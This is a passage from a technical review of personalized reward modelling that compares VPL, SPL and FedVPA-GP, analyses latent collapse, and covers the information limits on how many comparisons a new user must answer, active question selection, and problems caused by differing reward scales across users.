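Here $\mu$ and $\ell$ are the mean and log-variance vectors for the original context, $\mu'$ and $\ell'$ are those for the reversed one, and $\eta$ is 0.1. The first term has its maximum value of 1 if the encoder ignores the answers and outputs the same nonzero mean for both contexts, and is zero if the means are exact opposites.

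Because the cosine ignores length, the two means can differ in length. The encoder can therefore treat an answer for cats as stronger evidence than an answer for dogs, as it had to in the earlier example with indifferent users.

The guidance loss has a weight of $10^{-5}$, so it adds at most 0.000011 to the total loss. It still matters in some experiments, probably for the same reason that a tiny KL penalty can move an encoder when the labels have little effect on it.

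SPL then transforms a sample from the encoder's Gaussian with a normalizing flow. The encoder outputs an additional vector, $c$ for the original context and $c'$ for the reversed one, and SPL splits this information into two parts:

$$c_d = \tfrac{1}{2}(c - c'), \qquad c_s = \tfrac{1}{2}(c + c').$$

Reversing every answer changes the sign of $c_d$ and leaves $c_s$ the same. Each step of the flow computes

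$$z_k = \mu_k(z_{k-1}, c_d) + \sigma_k(z_{k-1}, c_s) \odot z_{k-1},$$

where the networks $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ produce a shift and a scale for every coordinate. They compute each coordinate's values from the preceding coordinates only. This makes it easy to track how the flow changes the probability density, which the KL term requires.

The split keeps the topics of the questions from outweighing the user's answers. Content that stays the same when the labels are reversed cancels out of $c_d$, so the shift depends mainly on the user's choices. If the encoder's output doesn't depend on those choices, $c_d$ is zero.

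Kim and Kim prove that, under certain smoothness assumptions, splitting the vector gives a smaller upper bound on how far the final predictions can depart from mirror symmetry. A smaller bound does not guarantee a smaller error, so the case for the split depends on the experiments.

The remaining component is the scale-and-shift decoder described earlier. SPL adds little computation compared with VPL. Training on UF-P-4 with Llama-3.1-8B took 23.9 GPU-hours for SPL and 23.8 for VPL.

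### SPL on UF-P-4

With Llama-3.1-8B and a KL weight of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, SPL predicted 62.2% of choices correctly, and 96% of its latent dimensions were active. VPL predicted 57.1% correctly with no active dimensions, and BTL predicted 57.4%. The results were similar at KL weights ten times smaller and ten times larger. With Llama-3.2-3B, SPL scored between 61.5% and 61.6% at all three weights, while VPL stayed at about 57% with no active dimensions.

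Kim and Kim removed SPL's components in different combinations. The table shows their results on UF-P-4 with Llama-3.1-8B.

| Guidance loss | Split flow | SPL decoder | Accuracy (%) | Active units (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | 57.18 | 0 |
| No | Yes | No | 59.10 | 11.03 |
| No | No | Yes | 56.95 | 0 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 56.87 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 62.14 | 94.24 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 62.08 | 93.07 |
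| Yes | Yes | Yes | 62.21 | 96.19 |

Every version without the flow collapsed. The flow also needed either the guidance loss or the decoder, but having both added almost nothing.

How much each component contributes depends on the language model, and the guidance loss mattered more with Llama-3.2-3B. Removing it from SPL lowered accuracy from 61.56% to 58.53%, even though 79% of the units stayed active. Adding it to plain VPL raised the share of active units from zero to 46%, but raised accuracy only from 57.03% to 57.56%.

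Kim and Kim attribute the flow's success to its ability to represent distributions with several peaks, which a Gaussian cannot do. This seems unlikely to be the whole reason, because each user has only one type, even though the population has several. After eight informative answers, the posterior should have most of its probability on the user's type. A Gaussian encoder can represent such a population by placing different users in different regions, as VPL did on Pets.

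Splitting the flow accounts for part of the gain. With Llama-3.1-8B, adding a standard flow to VPL raised accuracy from 57.14% to 58.65%. Adding the guidance loss and the SPL decoder raised it to 60.56%, and replacing the standard flow with the split one raised it to 62.21%. Adding more steps to the flow did not always help. Accuracy was 60.58% with one step, 62.21% with two and 61.92% with four.

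### The test with noisy labels

To test robustness, Kim and Kim reversed 25% of the preference labels in UF-P-4 and trained on Llama-3.2-3B. SPL's accuracy was 61.41%, compared with 61.56% on the original data. VPL again had no active units and scored 56.98%.

The labels used for scoring must have been clean. If a quarter of them had also been reversed, VPL's original 57.03% would have fallen to about 53.5% even if the model had not become worse. SPL's small drop in accuracy is plausible, because random reversals push the predicted probabilities toward 0.5 without changing which response a user is more likely to choose. A context of eight answers can also identify a user's type even when a quarter of them are wrong.

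Without its decoder, SPL scored 58.08% on the noisy data, although 80% of its units were active. Kim and Kim conclude that the decoder is essential for robustness to noise. Removing the decoder made almost no difference on clean data, but that test used Llama-3.1-8B, while the noise test used Llama-3.2-3B. The lower score could come from the noise, the change of language model, or both. Testing SPL without its decoder on clean data with Llama-3.2-3B would separate the two effects.

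Removing both the decoder and the guidance loss caused a complete collapse on the noisy data, with an accuracy of 56.92%. The flow alone did not prevent collapse in this setting.

### An active latent that improves nothing

VPL behaved differently on Kim and Kim's version of UF-P-2, where it collapsed at some KL weights but not at others.

| KL weight | Active units, 3B (%) | Accuracy, 3B (%) | Active units, 8B (%) | Accuracy, 8B (%) |
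|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0 | 62.04 | 0 | 62.46 |
| $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 88 | 62.37 | 91 | 62.66 |
| $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 14 | 62.29 | 91 | 62.54 |
| BTL, for comparison | – | 62.25 | – | 62.59 |

VPL collapsed at the smallest KL weight with both language models, but not at a weight ten times larger. If the KL penalty were the main cause of collapse, the smallest weight should have been the safest. Part of the reason could be that the number of active units depends on the latent's scale, and a weaker penalty does less to keep the latent's values spread out. But Kim and Kim report that the encoder gave fixed means and variances in the runs without active units, which points to a real collapse. Poddar and colleagues set the weight to zero on their own version of the dataset and had no such problem, so the data and the training procedure probably matter more than the exact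 weight.

At a weight of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, about 90% of the units were active, but accuracy was only 0.1 points above BTL with each language model, which is within the variation between runs. The encoder gave different contexts different means, but these did not make the reward model more accurate. The means may have reflected the subjects of the questions, or the reward model may have ignored them. Counting active units can reveal a collapsed encoder, but a high share of them is therefore not evidence of personalization.

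SPL's advantage on UF-P-2 was also small. With Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 63.71%, 1.1 points above BTL, and 97% of its units were active. Kim and Kim's two-dimensional plots show SPL separating the user types much more clearly than VPL does, so one would expect a larger gain if the types often disagree. Kim and Kim did not test a model that is told each user's type, which would show how much knowing the type could improve accuracy.

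### Collapse when each user's data stay local

Koo and colleagues argue that collapse is a greater danger in federated learning, because each device, or client, has few labels and cannot see other users' data. Their KL weight, 0.01, is also much larger than Kim and Kim's. With this weight, a divergence of 0.818 nats in each of 32 coordinates would add 0.26 nats to the loss, about a hundred times the corresponding penalty in SPL. Raising the predicted probability of one label from 0.5 to 0.9 would still reduce the loss by more than this, but a weaker preference might not.

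FedVPA-GP makes it cheaper for users to differ by replacing the standard Gaussian prior with a mixture of the distributions that other clients reported in the previous round:

$$p_i(z) = \sum_j w_j\, \mathcal{N}(z; \mu_j, \sigma_j^2).$$

Each client learns its own weights $w_j$, so it can rely more on similar clients, which can greatly reduce the KL divergence. For example, a distribution with mean 1 and variance 0.25 in all 32 coordinates has a KL divergence of 26.2 nats from a standard Gaussian, but at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, from a mixture with half its weight on an identical distribution.

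The mixture prior does not create differences between users, though. If every client has the same distribution, the mixture equals it too and the penalty is zero. FedVPA-GP therefore adds a loss that pulls clients toward separate reference points, called prototypes:

$$\|z - p_{c(i)}\|^2 + \gamma\, \|PP^\top - I\|^2.$$

The server sorts the clients' average latents into equal-sized clusters, and $p_{c(i)}$ is the prototype for client $i$'s cluster. The rows of $P$ are the prototypes, and the second term, with $\gamma = 0.1$, keeps them orthogonal. The experiments use two prototypes, one for each kind of preference in the data.

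This loss pushes the latents apart whether or not the separation reflects preferences. The clustering always produces two groups, even from clients whose differences are random, and the encoder can learn to separate the groups by any feature of their data. Clients with helpfulness or harmlessness data probably also discuss different subjects, so the encoder could separate them by subject instead of preference.

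Koo and colleagues also cap the encoder's variance so that the encoder cannot match a wide prior by widening its own distribution. With a standard Gaussian prior, a cap of 0.25 would keep the KL divergence at 0.32 nats or more per coordinate, even with a mean of zero. But the encoder could still give every user the same mean. For Qwen-2 0.5B, they also randomly remove the base model's choice scores, as described earlier.

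### FedVPA-GP on HH-RLHF

The experiments use HH-RLHF, a dataset of comparisons between chatbot responses. Half the clients have only comparisons judged for helpfulness, and the other half only comparisons judged for harmlessness. FedVPL is Koo and colleagues' direct adaptation of VPL, with a standard Gaussian prior and no prototype loss. FedBiscuit is a federated method without user latents. The table shows the percentage of cases in which a GPT-4-class judge preferred each method's responses to those of the unmodified Gemma-2B.

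| Method | Helpful, 10 clients | Harmless, 10 clients | Helpful, 100 clients | Harmless, 100 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedBiscuit | 51.65 | 82.45 | 43.44 | 76.05 |
| FedVPL | 66.82 | 89.15 | 53.25 | 80.42 |
| FedVPA-GP | 73.21 | 96.34 | 60.15 | 92.45 |

Koo and colleagues say that FedVPL collapsed, based on two-dimensional plots in which the two kinds of client overlap. They do not report how many latent units were active, and the win rates do not fit a complete collapse. A latent that is the same for everyone cannot personalize anything, but FedVPL beat FedBiscuit by 15 points on helpfulness with 10 clients.

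A test on new clients supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained on 10 clients and inferred latents for 10 others without updating the model. FedVPL's helpfulness win rate fell from 56.23% on the training clients to 49.25% on the new ones, and its harmlessness win rate fell from 83.82% to 75.21%. A collapsed latent would have worked equally well for both groups, so the drop looks more like overfitting to the training clients. FedVPA-GP's win rates fell by only two points on helpfulness and three on harmlessness.

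It is hard to tell how much of FedVPA-GP's advantage comes from the remedies. Each evaluation used at most 30 responses, which gives a win rate near 66% a standard error of about 9 points. With 10 clients, the helpfulness gap between FedVPL and FedVPA-GP was 6 points, which is smaller than that error. The reported spreads of one to three points seem too small for samples this small, unless each figure pools many evaluations.

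Results with unequal groups also cast doubt on whether the prototypes are responsible for the personalization. With eight helpfulness clients and two harmlessness clients, equal-sized clusters must assign at least three helpfulness clients to the same prototype as harmlessness clients. If the prototypes were responsible, these wrong assignments should have lowered the scores more than they did. On Qwen-2 0.5B, FedVPA-GP still scored 68.25% on helpfulness and 87.23% on harmlessness, close to its results with equal groups. The selector's published equations also cannot represent a preference between responses, which is another reason to doubt that better latents produced the gains.

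## How many comparisons a new user must answer

An encoder cannot extract more information about a user than their answers contain, and a few answers may contain very little. The amount depends on how users differ, which questions they get, and how often they answer by mistake.

### At most one bit per answer

A choice between two options has two possible outcomes, so $N$ answers can distinguish at most $2^N$ kinds of user. Distinguishing the two types in Pets takes one answer, and distinguishing the four types in UF-P-4 takes at least two.

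Poddar and colleagues also built a task with many more possibilities. A simulated robot must put a bowl in one of five places in a home, and 100 simulated users each have their own ranking of the places. The five places can be ranked in $5! = 120$ ways. Six answers can distinguish only 64 rankings, so finding a user's whole ranking takes at least seven answers.

Seven answers are enough only if each question can depend on earlier answers. A list of questions fixed in advance has to contain all ten pairs of places, because swapping two places that are next to each other in a user's ranking changes only the answer to the comparison between them. Without that comparison, we cannot tell which of the two the user prefers.

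The robot only has to identify the user's favorite place, but a fixed list must still contain all ten pairs, because any two places could be a user's top two. Suppose the list has eight of the ten pairs and all rankings are equally common. For one user in five, the list lacks the pair made up of their top two places. The robot then has to guess which of the two is the favorite, so it can satisfy at most 90% of users. If each question can depend on earlier answers, four questions are enough. The user compares the winner of each comparison with the next place, and the last winner is the favorite.

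Unreliable answers carry less than one bit. If an answer is right with probability $p$, it carries at most

$$1 + p \log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, which is 0.53 when $p$ is 0.9 and 0.19 when $p$ is 0.75. Picking out one of 120 rankings takes 6.9 bits, so it requires roughly 13 answers at the higher reliability and 37 at the lower one.

### Questions that every type answers alike

Many questions carry no information about the user's type, however reliable the answers are. In Pets, only one of the six pairings of animals, dogs with cats, is divergent. If the context were $N$ random pairs, the chance that none of them compared dogs with cats would be $(5/6)^N$. A model that has seen no such pair can do no better than chance on a dog-cat target. The table assumes equal groups and perfectly consistent users.

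| Random pairs in the context | Chance of no dog-cat pair | Best possible accuracy on dog-cat targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 58% |
| 2 | 69% | 65% |
| 4 | 48% | 76% |
| 8 | 23% | 88% |
| 16 | 5% | 97% |

VPL's own Pets contexts contained only dog-cat pairs, so its perfect score there does not show how many ordinary comparisons a user would have to answer before one was informative.

UF-P-4 lies between these extremes, because each of its questions separates some types from others but no single question can tell all four apart. Suppose that each of the seven ways to split four types into two groups is equally common. Two random questions then identify a user's type 51% of the time, three questions 77%, and four questions 90%. The real figures are probably lower, since a response that scores well on honesty often scores well on truthfulness too, and few questions would separate those two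 types.

### Outvoting wrong answers

When users sometimes answer wrongly, even divergent questions need repeating. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, one divergent answer identifies the type 75% of the time. A majority of three answers is right 84% of the time, a majority of five 90%, and a majority of seven 93%. Adding one more answer to an odd number, such as an eighth to seven, doesn't help because it can only create a tie or confirm the existing majority.

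When both difficulties are present, as with eight random Pets pairs and a quarter of the labels wrong, the best possible method identifies the user's type about 70% of the time. With a single dog-cat question and the same error rate, it does so 75% of the time.

Random reversals are a simple model of human error. Under the BTL model, people make mistakes mostly on pairs they value almost equally and seldom on pairs where they have a strong preference. The most useful questions are therefore those where the types have large reward gaps in opposite directions, because the types then favor different answers and users seldom answer incorrectly.

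### When tastes vary continuously

Real users probably don't fall into a few types. If preferences vary continuously, no finite number of answers determines them exactly, and the number needed depends on how much error is acceptable. *As you like it* (Massimino and Davenport, 2018) calculates this number for the ideal-point model, in which items and users are points in the same $n$-dimensional space and users prefer the nearer of two items. The items' positions are known, and the task is to find a new user's position.

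Each answer shows on which side of a boundary the user lies, where the boundary consists of all points equally far from the two items. Suppose the user is somewhere within a distance $R$ of the center, and the estimate should be within $\varepsilon$ of the truth. Massimino and Davenport proved that random comparisons achieve this for every user if their number is proportional to $nR/\varepsilon$, apart from logarithmic factors. They also proved that no fixed list with fewer than

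$$\frac{2}{e}\cdot\frac{nR}{\varepsilon}$$

comparisons can guarantee that accuracy.

A fixed list of comparisons is inefficient because it spreads its boundaries over the whole space, and most of them miss the small region that contains a particular user. After each round of comparisons, Massimino and Davenport's adaptive method centers the next items on the current estimate and halves the search radius. Each round halves the error with the same number of comparisons, so the total grows only with the logarithm of $R/\varepsilon$.

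The table gives the minimum number of comparisons for users whose answers always match their preferences. The last column follows from a counting argument, since $N$ answers create at most $2^N$ regions and filling the space takes at least $(2R/\varepsilon)^n$ regions of width $\varepsilon$.

| Dimensions | Allowed error | Minimum, fixed list | Minimum, adaptive questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $R/10$ | 15 | 9 |
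| 2 | $R/100$ | 148 | 16 |
| 8 | $R/10$ | 59 | 35 |
| 8 | $R/100$ | 589 | 62 |
| 32 | $R/10$ | 236 | 139 |

The number of comparisons a new user must answer depends on how many ways users actually differ, not on how many coordinates the latent has. VPL's language latents have at least 512 coordinates, and two to eight answers could never determine each one independently. But users in UF-P-2 differ in only one respect, and one answer is enough to determine it.

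The choice of items matters in the continuous model for the same reason as in Pets. If the items are very spread out, many boundaries pass outside the region that contains the users, so everyone answers those questions the same way. If all the items lie close to the center, the boundaries do too, and the answers show the direction of a user's taste but not its strength. In Massimino and Davenport's simulations with two dimensions and 50 comparisons, an intermediate spread gave the smallest error, as their theory predicts.

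When some answers are wrong, the guaranteed limit on the error falls more slowly as comparisons are added. With perfect answers, doubling the number of comparisons roughly halves this limit. With noisy answers, one part of it shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving that part takes four times as many. Another part is proportional to the share of reversed answers and does not shrink with more comparisons, because the proof allows someone to reverse the most damaging ones.

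The constants in this guarantee are very loose, and it is useful only if fewer than about one answer in 500 is wrong. In simulations with five dimensions and 1,000 comparisons, though, the estimates became much worse only when more than about 17% of the answers were wrong, even though the test reversed the answers that should have been the clearest. But 1,000 comparisons is far more than a new user would tolerate.

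### What other users' answers save

The discussion so far assumes that the positions of the items are known. In practice, a system must learn from data which features of the items matter, and one user's answers are too few for this. Pooling answers from many users reduces the number of comparisons each user must answer.

Park, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Completion*, studied a table of scores with one row per user and one column per item. They assumed that the table has rank $r$, which means that each user's scores are a weighted sum of $r$ patterns shared by everyone. Users choose between items according to the BTL model. With $d_1$ users and $d_2$ items, they proved that learning everyone's preferences takes about

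$$r\left(1 + \frac{d_2}{d_1}\right)$$

comparisons per user, up to logarithmic factors, and that no method can do with substantially fewer. With five patterns, 10,000 users and 1,000 items, the formula gives 5.5. When there are many more users than items, the number of items hardly matters.

The 5.5 is only a rough guide. In this example, the squared logarithm in the upper bound would multiply it by almost 90, and the bound also contains an unknown constant. The result also requires balanced sampling, meaning that no combination of user and item appears much more often than average.

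A language model can always produce new responses, so a separate column for each one makes little sense. *One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022) instead describes each item by $d$ known features. Its model is another ideal-point model, but it also learns a distance metric shared by all users, which can capture, for example, that lightness matters more than hue when people compare colors. The metric has $D = d(d+1)/2$ unknown numbers, and each user's ideal point has $d$.

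In the idealized case where $K$ users report exact differences in distance, identifying their ideal points and the shared metric takes at least $d + D/K$ answers per user on average. Canal and colleagues constructed sets of questions that reach this minimum. With ten features, $d = 10$ and $D = 55$, so a single user would have to give 65 answers. With 55 users, each would have to give 11, ten for their own ideal point and one toward the shared metric.

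They proved a similar result for noisy choices between two items. Once the number of users is at least proportional to $d$, the number of comparisons needed per user grows only in proportion to $d$, apart from logarithmic factors. If only $r$ combinations of the features matter, it grows in proportion to $r$. Their proof of the second result needs a number of users proportional to $d^2$, although they expect a number proportional to $d$ to be enough.

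They also tested the model on the color preferences of 48 people, who had each judged every pair of 37 colors in both orders. Predictions were markedly worse with a standard measure of how similar colors look than with a learned metric. With fewer than 20 comparisons per person, one metric for everyone predicted slightly better than a separate metric for each person, but with many comparisons the separate metrics predicted better. This suggests that people share structure that helps prediction when there are few comparisons, but that using one metric for everyone reduces accuracy when there are many.

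### What a learned encoder inherits from the theory

VPL benefits from pooling in the same way. The encoder and the reward model learn which features matter from the training users' answers, so a new user's answers only have to show that user's preferences about those features. The minimum numbers of comparisons still apply to VPL, as they do to any method, because they follow from how much information the answers contain. For example, six binary answers have only 64 possible combinations, so no encoder can use them to distinguish all of 120 equally common rankings.

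Guarantees that a certain number of answers will be enough do not carry over to an encoder, because they assume a correct model and a method that fits the data by optimization. An encoder can waste information through its amortization gap, and training may never teach it to use long contexts. This may explain why Kalra and colleagues found that VPL with a fixed-size encoder did poorly even with many answers. The proofs by Park and colleagues and by Canal and colleagues also cover only users whose answers the method fitted, so they do not cover a new user whose tastes differ from those of everyone in the training data.

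This last limitation is serious when there are few training users. Canal and colleagues' count suggests that there should be at least as many users as features in the shared metric. A dataset with two or four simulated types has thousands of labels but very little information about how people can differ.

### Accuracy with short and unreliable contexts

In Poddar and colleagues' household-tidying task, the robot must put away a kitchen object such as a spoon or a bowl. Some simulated users sort their things by function and others by material. The robot learns where a user keeps some of the other objects, infers the sorting rule, and applies it to the new one. Accuracy rose as the robot asked more questions. Some objects go to the same place under both rules, so asking about them doesn't show which rule the user follows. With more questions, the robot is more likely to ask about an object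 that the two rules put in different places.

Longer contexts also gave higher accuracy when some answers were unreliable. Poddar and colleagues tested this by randomly reversing context labels, and VPL still beat BTL and distributional preference learning when a quarter of the labels were wrong.

The voting arithmetic gives a possible size for this effect on UF-P-2, where every question is divergent. The assumption is again that a model predicts 77% of choices correctly when it knows the user's type and 23% when it has the wrong type. If a quarter of the context labels are wrong, a majority vote would give about 64% accuracy with two answers and 73% with eight.

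VPL's robustness is somewhat surprising because the simulated users in its training data never contradicted themselves. A model trained on such data could learn to rely completely on any single answer. Attention probably still combines the comparisons in something like a vote. Training on contexts with some reversed labels would directly train the encoder in how much weight to give each answer.

Kim and Kim tested SPL and VPL with Llama-3.2-3B on their version of UF-P-4, using two to four comparisons per user instead of up to eight.

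| Method | Accuracy, up to 8 pairs | Accuracy, 2 to 4 pairs | Active units, 2 to 4 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTL | 57.07% | 56.94% | – |
| VPL | 57.03% | 56.92% | 31% |
| SPL | 61.56% | 58.12% | 61% |

Kim and Kim conclude that SPL encodes preferences effectively even with this little information. SPL still beat BTL, but the shorter contexts cut its lead by almost three quarters, from 4.5 points to 1.2. Their version of the dataset probably still contains pairs on which all the types agree, so two to four questions may include none that separates a user's type from the others.

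The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving a trained model a short context, because Kim and Kim probably trained new models on the short contexts. BTL's score changed slightly even though BTL doesn't use the context, and VPL's share of active units rose from zero to 31%. Some of SPL's drop may come from weaker training, and a model trained on up to eight pairs could do better or worse when a user supplies only three. VPL's result is another case in which an active latent didn't improve accuracy.

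### Choosing the questions

If most questions are uninformative, asking more informative ones can save more effort than improving the encoder. VPL chooses questions by mutual information, which measures how much the answers are expected to reduce uncertainty about $z$.

In the earlier two-type example, where 90% of answers fit the user's type, the answer to a dog-cat question has 0.53 bits of mutual information with the user's type, and the answer to a bird-rabbit question has none. Two dog-cat questions together have 0.74 bits, less than the 1.06 from adding their separate values, because the second answer mostly repeats the first. VPL therefore scores whole sets of questions.

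Poddar and colleagues' procedure has five steps:

1. Sample a set of $Q$ questions at random from the dataset, where $Q$ is between two and eight.
2. List every possible pattern of answers. There are $2^Q$ of them, from 4 to 256.
3. Run the encoder on each pattern to get a Gaussian over $z$.
4. Compute how much information the answers would give about $z$, treating all patterns as equally likely.
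5. Repeat this for many random sets and keep the set with the highest score.

The search must sample sets of questions because a pool of 100 contains about 186 billion sets of eight. It runs once, after training, and every new user then answers the same questions. The method therefore needs little computation for each user, but it cannot adapt later questions to earlier answers.

With equally likely patterns, the score in step 4 is

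$$I = \frac{1}{2^Q}\sum_{y} \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid y) \,\|\, \bar q(z)\big),$$

where $y$ is a pattern of answers and $\bar q$ is the average of the $2^Q$ Gaussians. If every pattern leads to the same Gaussian, the score is zero. If the patterns lead to widely separated Gaussians, the score approaches its maximum of $Q$ bits. Poddar and colleagues state that the information has a closed-form solution. An average of several Gaussians is not itself a Gaussian, though, and its entropy has no simple formula, so the calculation presumably relies on an approximation.

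In the control tasks, policies that used the chosen questions performed better than those that used random ones. Poddar and colleagues report in their main text that half as many questions gave the same performance, but in their appendix that about two chosen questions were comparable to about eight random ones. The reduction may depend on the task and the level of performance. Either figure is plausible where users have only two possible goals, because one well-chosen comparison can then be enough to identify a user's goal.

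Treating all patterns of answers as equally likely can distort the scores. In the two-type example, a user contradicts themselves on two dog-cat questions only 18% of the time, but the assumption sets this rate at 50%. The score for two such questions then falls to 0.45 bits, below the 0.53 bits for a single question. VPL compares sets of equal size, so this error won't make it favor fewer questions, but it may undervalue repeated questions on the same issue, which help correct answers outnumber wrong ones.

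The assumption also requires the encoder to process answers that no training user gave. Nobody in Pets prefers rabbits to birds, so nothing in training determines the encoder's output for that answer. If that output happens to differ from the output for the usual answer, the question gets a high score even though it reveals nothing about the user.

The method depends most of all on the encoder's variance. Suppose a question moves the mean to 0.05 or −0.05, depending on the answer. If the standard deviation is 1, the two Gaussians almost coincide, and the question scores about 0.002 bits. If the standard deviation is 0.01, they hardly overlap, and the same question scores nearly one full bit, even if the difference barely changes the reward model's output. When the variance is very small, almost every set of questions gets close to the maximum score, and the ranking of the sets becomes meaningless.

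Poddar and colleagues tested the method in their control tasks, where a KL term constrained the variance. They suggest it could also work for language models. But they trained their UltraFeedback models without a KL term, so choosing questions this way for those models would first require adding one or finding another way to obtain a meaningful measure of uncertainty.

The reward model can also be used to score a question. For many values of $z$ drawn from the prior, it gives the BTL probability of the answer. The entropy of the average probability minus the average of the separate entropies is the mutual information between $z$ and that answer. In the two-type example, the probabilities for the dog-cat question are 0.9 and 0.1. Their average of 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit, the separate entropies are each 0.47 bits, and the difference is the correct 0.53 bits. This method weights each answer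 by how likely it is and avoids running the encoder on impossible answers. It still requires that latents drawn from the prior resemble those of real users.

### Chosen questions for real people

Poddar and colleagues' results come from simulated users. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban et al., 2025) tested chosen questions against random ones on 960 Amazon Mechanical Turk participants. Its method, UserAlign, has no encoder and uses no data from other users. It generates a pool of responses to one request and asks the user to compare them until it can pick a good one.

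UserAlign represents each response by an embedding and assumes that the user's reward is a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates. After every answer, it finds the weights that best fit the answers so far and the set of weights that are still plausible. The next comparison pairs the best response under the current weights with the response that could beat it by the largest margin under any plausible weights. If that margin is small enough, UserAlign stops and returns the current best response.

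Pădurean and colleagues first derived a plausible set that allows for noisy answers and contains the true weights with high probability. This set shrinks too slowly for a real conversation. With their settings for text, which use 64 coordinates, the formula cannot rule out any weights until the user has answered more than 400 questions. The practical version therefore treats every answer as correct and discards all weights that contradict it. This makes the search much faster, but one mistaken answer can eliminate the user's true weights. Pădurean and colleagues consider it realistic to assume correct answers in short sessions about one specific task.

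The participants compared either 20 text responses to a question about food or 40 images for a request such as concept art for a video-game hero. Half followed their own taste, and the other half answered as a persona described to them. At the end, each participant compared the selected response with the generating model's standard response. The table shows how often participants preferred the selected one. Each figure for UserAlign and for random pairs comes from 120 sessions and has a standard error of 3 to 4 points.

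| Task and participants | Comparisons | Random pairs | UserAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, own taste | 5 | 73.3% | 79.2% |
| Food, own taste | 10 | 76.7% | 85.8% |
| Food, persona | 5 | 71.7% | 82.5% |
| Food, persona | 10 | 78.3% | 89.2% |
| Images, own taste | 10 | 78.3% | 79.8% |
| Images, own taste | 20 | 79.2% | 82.4% |
| Images, persona | 10 | 75.6% | 81.7% |
| Images, persona | 20 | 81.5% | 90.0% |

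With half as many comparisons, UserAlign did at least as well as random pairs in all four groups. This agrees with the more cautious of Poddar and colleagues' two figures. UserAlign's advantage is too small to be certain within most groups, but at the larger number of comparisons it averages about 8 points across the groups, more than three standard errors.

Most of the improvement came from asking the user a few comparisons, even random ones. A response picked at random from the pool beat the standard response 42% to 47% of the time. Five random comparisons about food raised the win rate to more than 70%, and choosing the comparisons well added 6 to 11 points.

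The gain from choosing questions was smallest for people who judged images by their own taste, at 1.5 points after ten comparisons and 3.2 after twenty. Personas such as a lover of classic adventure games give participants a clear and stable standard. People's own taste in images may be less consistent, or the 512-coordinate embedding may represent it poorly. In either case, a method that treats every answer as correct performs worse.

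The test may also favor UserAlign slightly, because people may stick with an option they have already chosen. Each of UserAlign's comparisons includes the response that currently looks best, so participants may have seen and chosen the final response several times before they compared it with the standard one.

These numbers cannot be used to estimate how many answers VPL would need. UserAlign only has to find a good response among 20 or 40, whereas VPL's latent should predict choices about any later request. But UserAlign starts from scratch with every request, while VPL could use what it learned from earlier users' answers. UserAlign's participants spent about seven and a half minutes per session, including the final evaluation, to get one response. If VPL's latent remained valid for later requests, the time a user spent answering would benefit all of them.

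## Reward scales that differ between users

A latent-conditioned reward model can predict every user's choices correctly and still give one user rewards ten times as large as another's. This difference is harmless if the model only has to predict which of two responses a user prefers, but it can do harm when developers use many users' rewards to train one policy, the system that acts or writes for all of them.

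### What comparisons fix

Poddar and colleagues illustrate the problem with two reward functions for the same pair of states. One gives rewards of 100 and 50, the other 50 and 0. The gap is 50 in both cases, so the BTL model makes the same prediction and no comparison can distinguish the two functions. This example shows that the offset is arbitrary, but it doesn't include a difference in scale. The offset can also differ from one value of $z$ to the next.

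Doubling a user's rewards doubles the gaps between them and changes the predictions. If a user picks dogs over cats 90% of the time, the gap has to be 2.2, because a gap of 4.4 would predict 98.8%. The scale can therefore be inferred from how often the user picks the option they usually reject. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that unlimited comparisons with exactly this kind of noise reveal the size of reward differences, whereas error-free comparisons leave the scale undetermined. The result requires the same pairs to come up many times and the noise to come from a single set of preferences. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) points out that a mixture of unlabeled users breaks the second condition.

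Preference datasets seldom come close to these conditions. In VPL's maze task, the simulated users always prefer the state nearer their goal, so a larger reward gap always lowers the loss, but the improvement soon becomes negligible. Raising the gap from 5 to 50 lowers the loss per label from 0.007 to almost exactly zero. The final gap then depends on how long training lasts and how strong the regularization is. Plain gradient descent on the gap itself, starting from zero, would need about 145 times as many steps to reach 10 as to reach 5.

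The reward scale can also change with the latent. In the earlier scale-and-shift decoder for Pets, the reward gap between dogs and cats is proportional to $z$. If it is 2.2 at $z = 1$, it is 1.1 at $z = 0.5$ and 4.4 at $z = 2$. Poddar and colleagues found that different latents produced rewards of very different sizes.

### How large rewards dominate a shared policy

Multiplying all of one user's rewards by ten does not change which behavior is best for that user, so a policy that receives $z$ as an input could in principle serve everyone, whatever their reward scales. Differences in scale cause problems during training because all users share the policy's weights.

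A standard policy-gradient update makes an action more likely in proportion to how far its return, the discounted sum of later rewards, exceeds the expected return. If one user's rewards are ten times as large as another's, the resulting updates are also ten times as large, and they prevail where the two users' updates conflict. Many algorithms also train a network to predict returns by minimizing the squared error, so the same relative error counts a hundred times as much for the user with the larger rewards.

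Offsets also cause problems. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Poddar and colleagues use, an extra reward of 50 at every step adds $50/(1 - 0.99) = 5{,}000$ to the return of an endless episode. The offset doesn't change any decisions, but the network has to learn to predict the added return. If episodes can end early, a positive offset also rewards the policy for prolonging them.

*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (Hessel, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect of reward scale by training one agent on 57 Atari games. With the games' original rewards, the agent's median score was 0.3%, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player's score. PopArt raised the median to 107.0%. It keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the returns in each game and trains on normalized returns. Whenever these statistics change, it adjusts the last layer of the value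 network so that the network's predictions in the original units stay the same.

Clipping each reward to a fixed range is a simpler remedy, but it leaves some imbalance because games also differ in how often they give rewards. Adding PopArt to an agent trained with clipped rewards raised its median score from 59.7% to 110.7%. Atari scores probably vary more than the rewards that one network assigns to different users, so differences in scale may harm personalization less. PopArt also relies on a known list of games, whereas VPL's latent $z$ is continuous and a new user's value may not have appeared in training.

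### Replacing rewards with win probabilities

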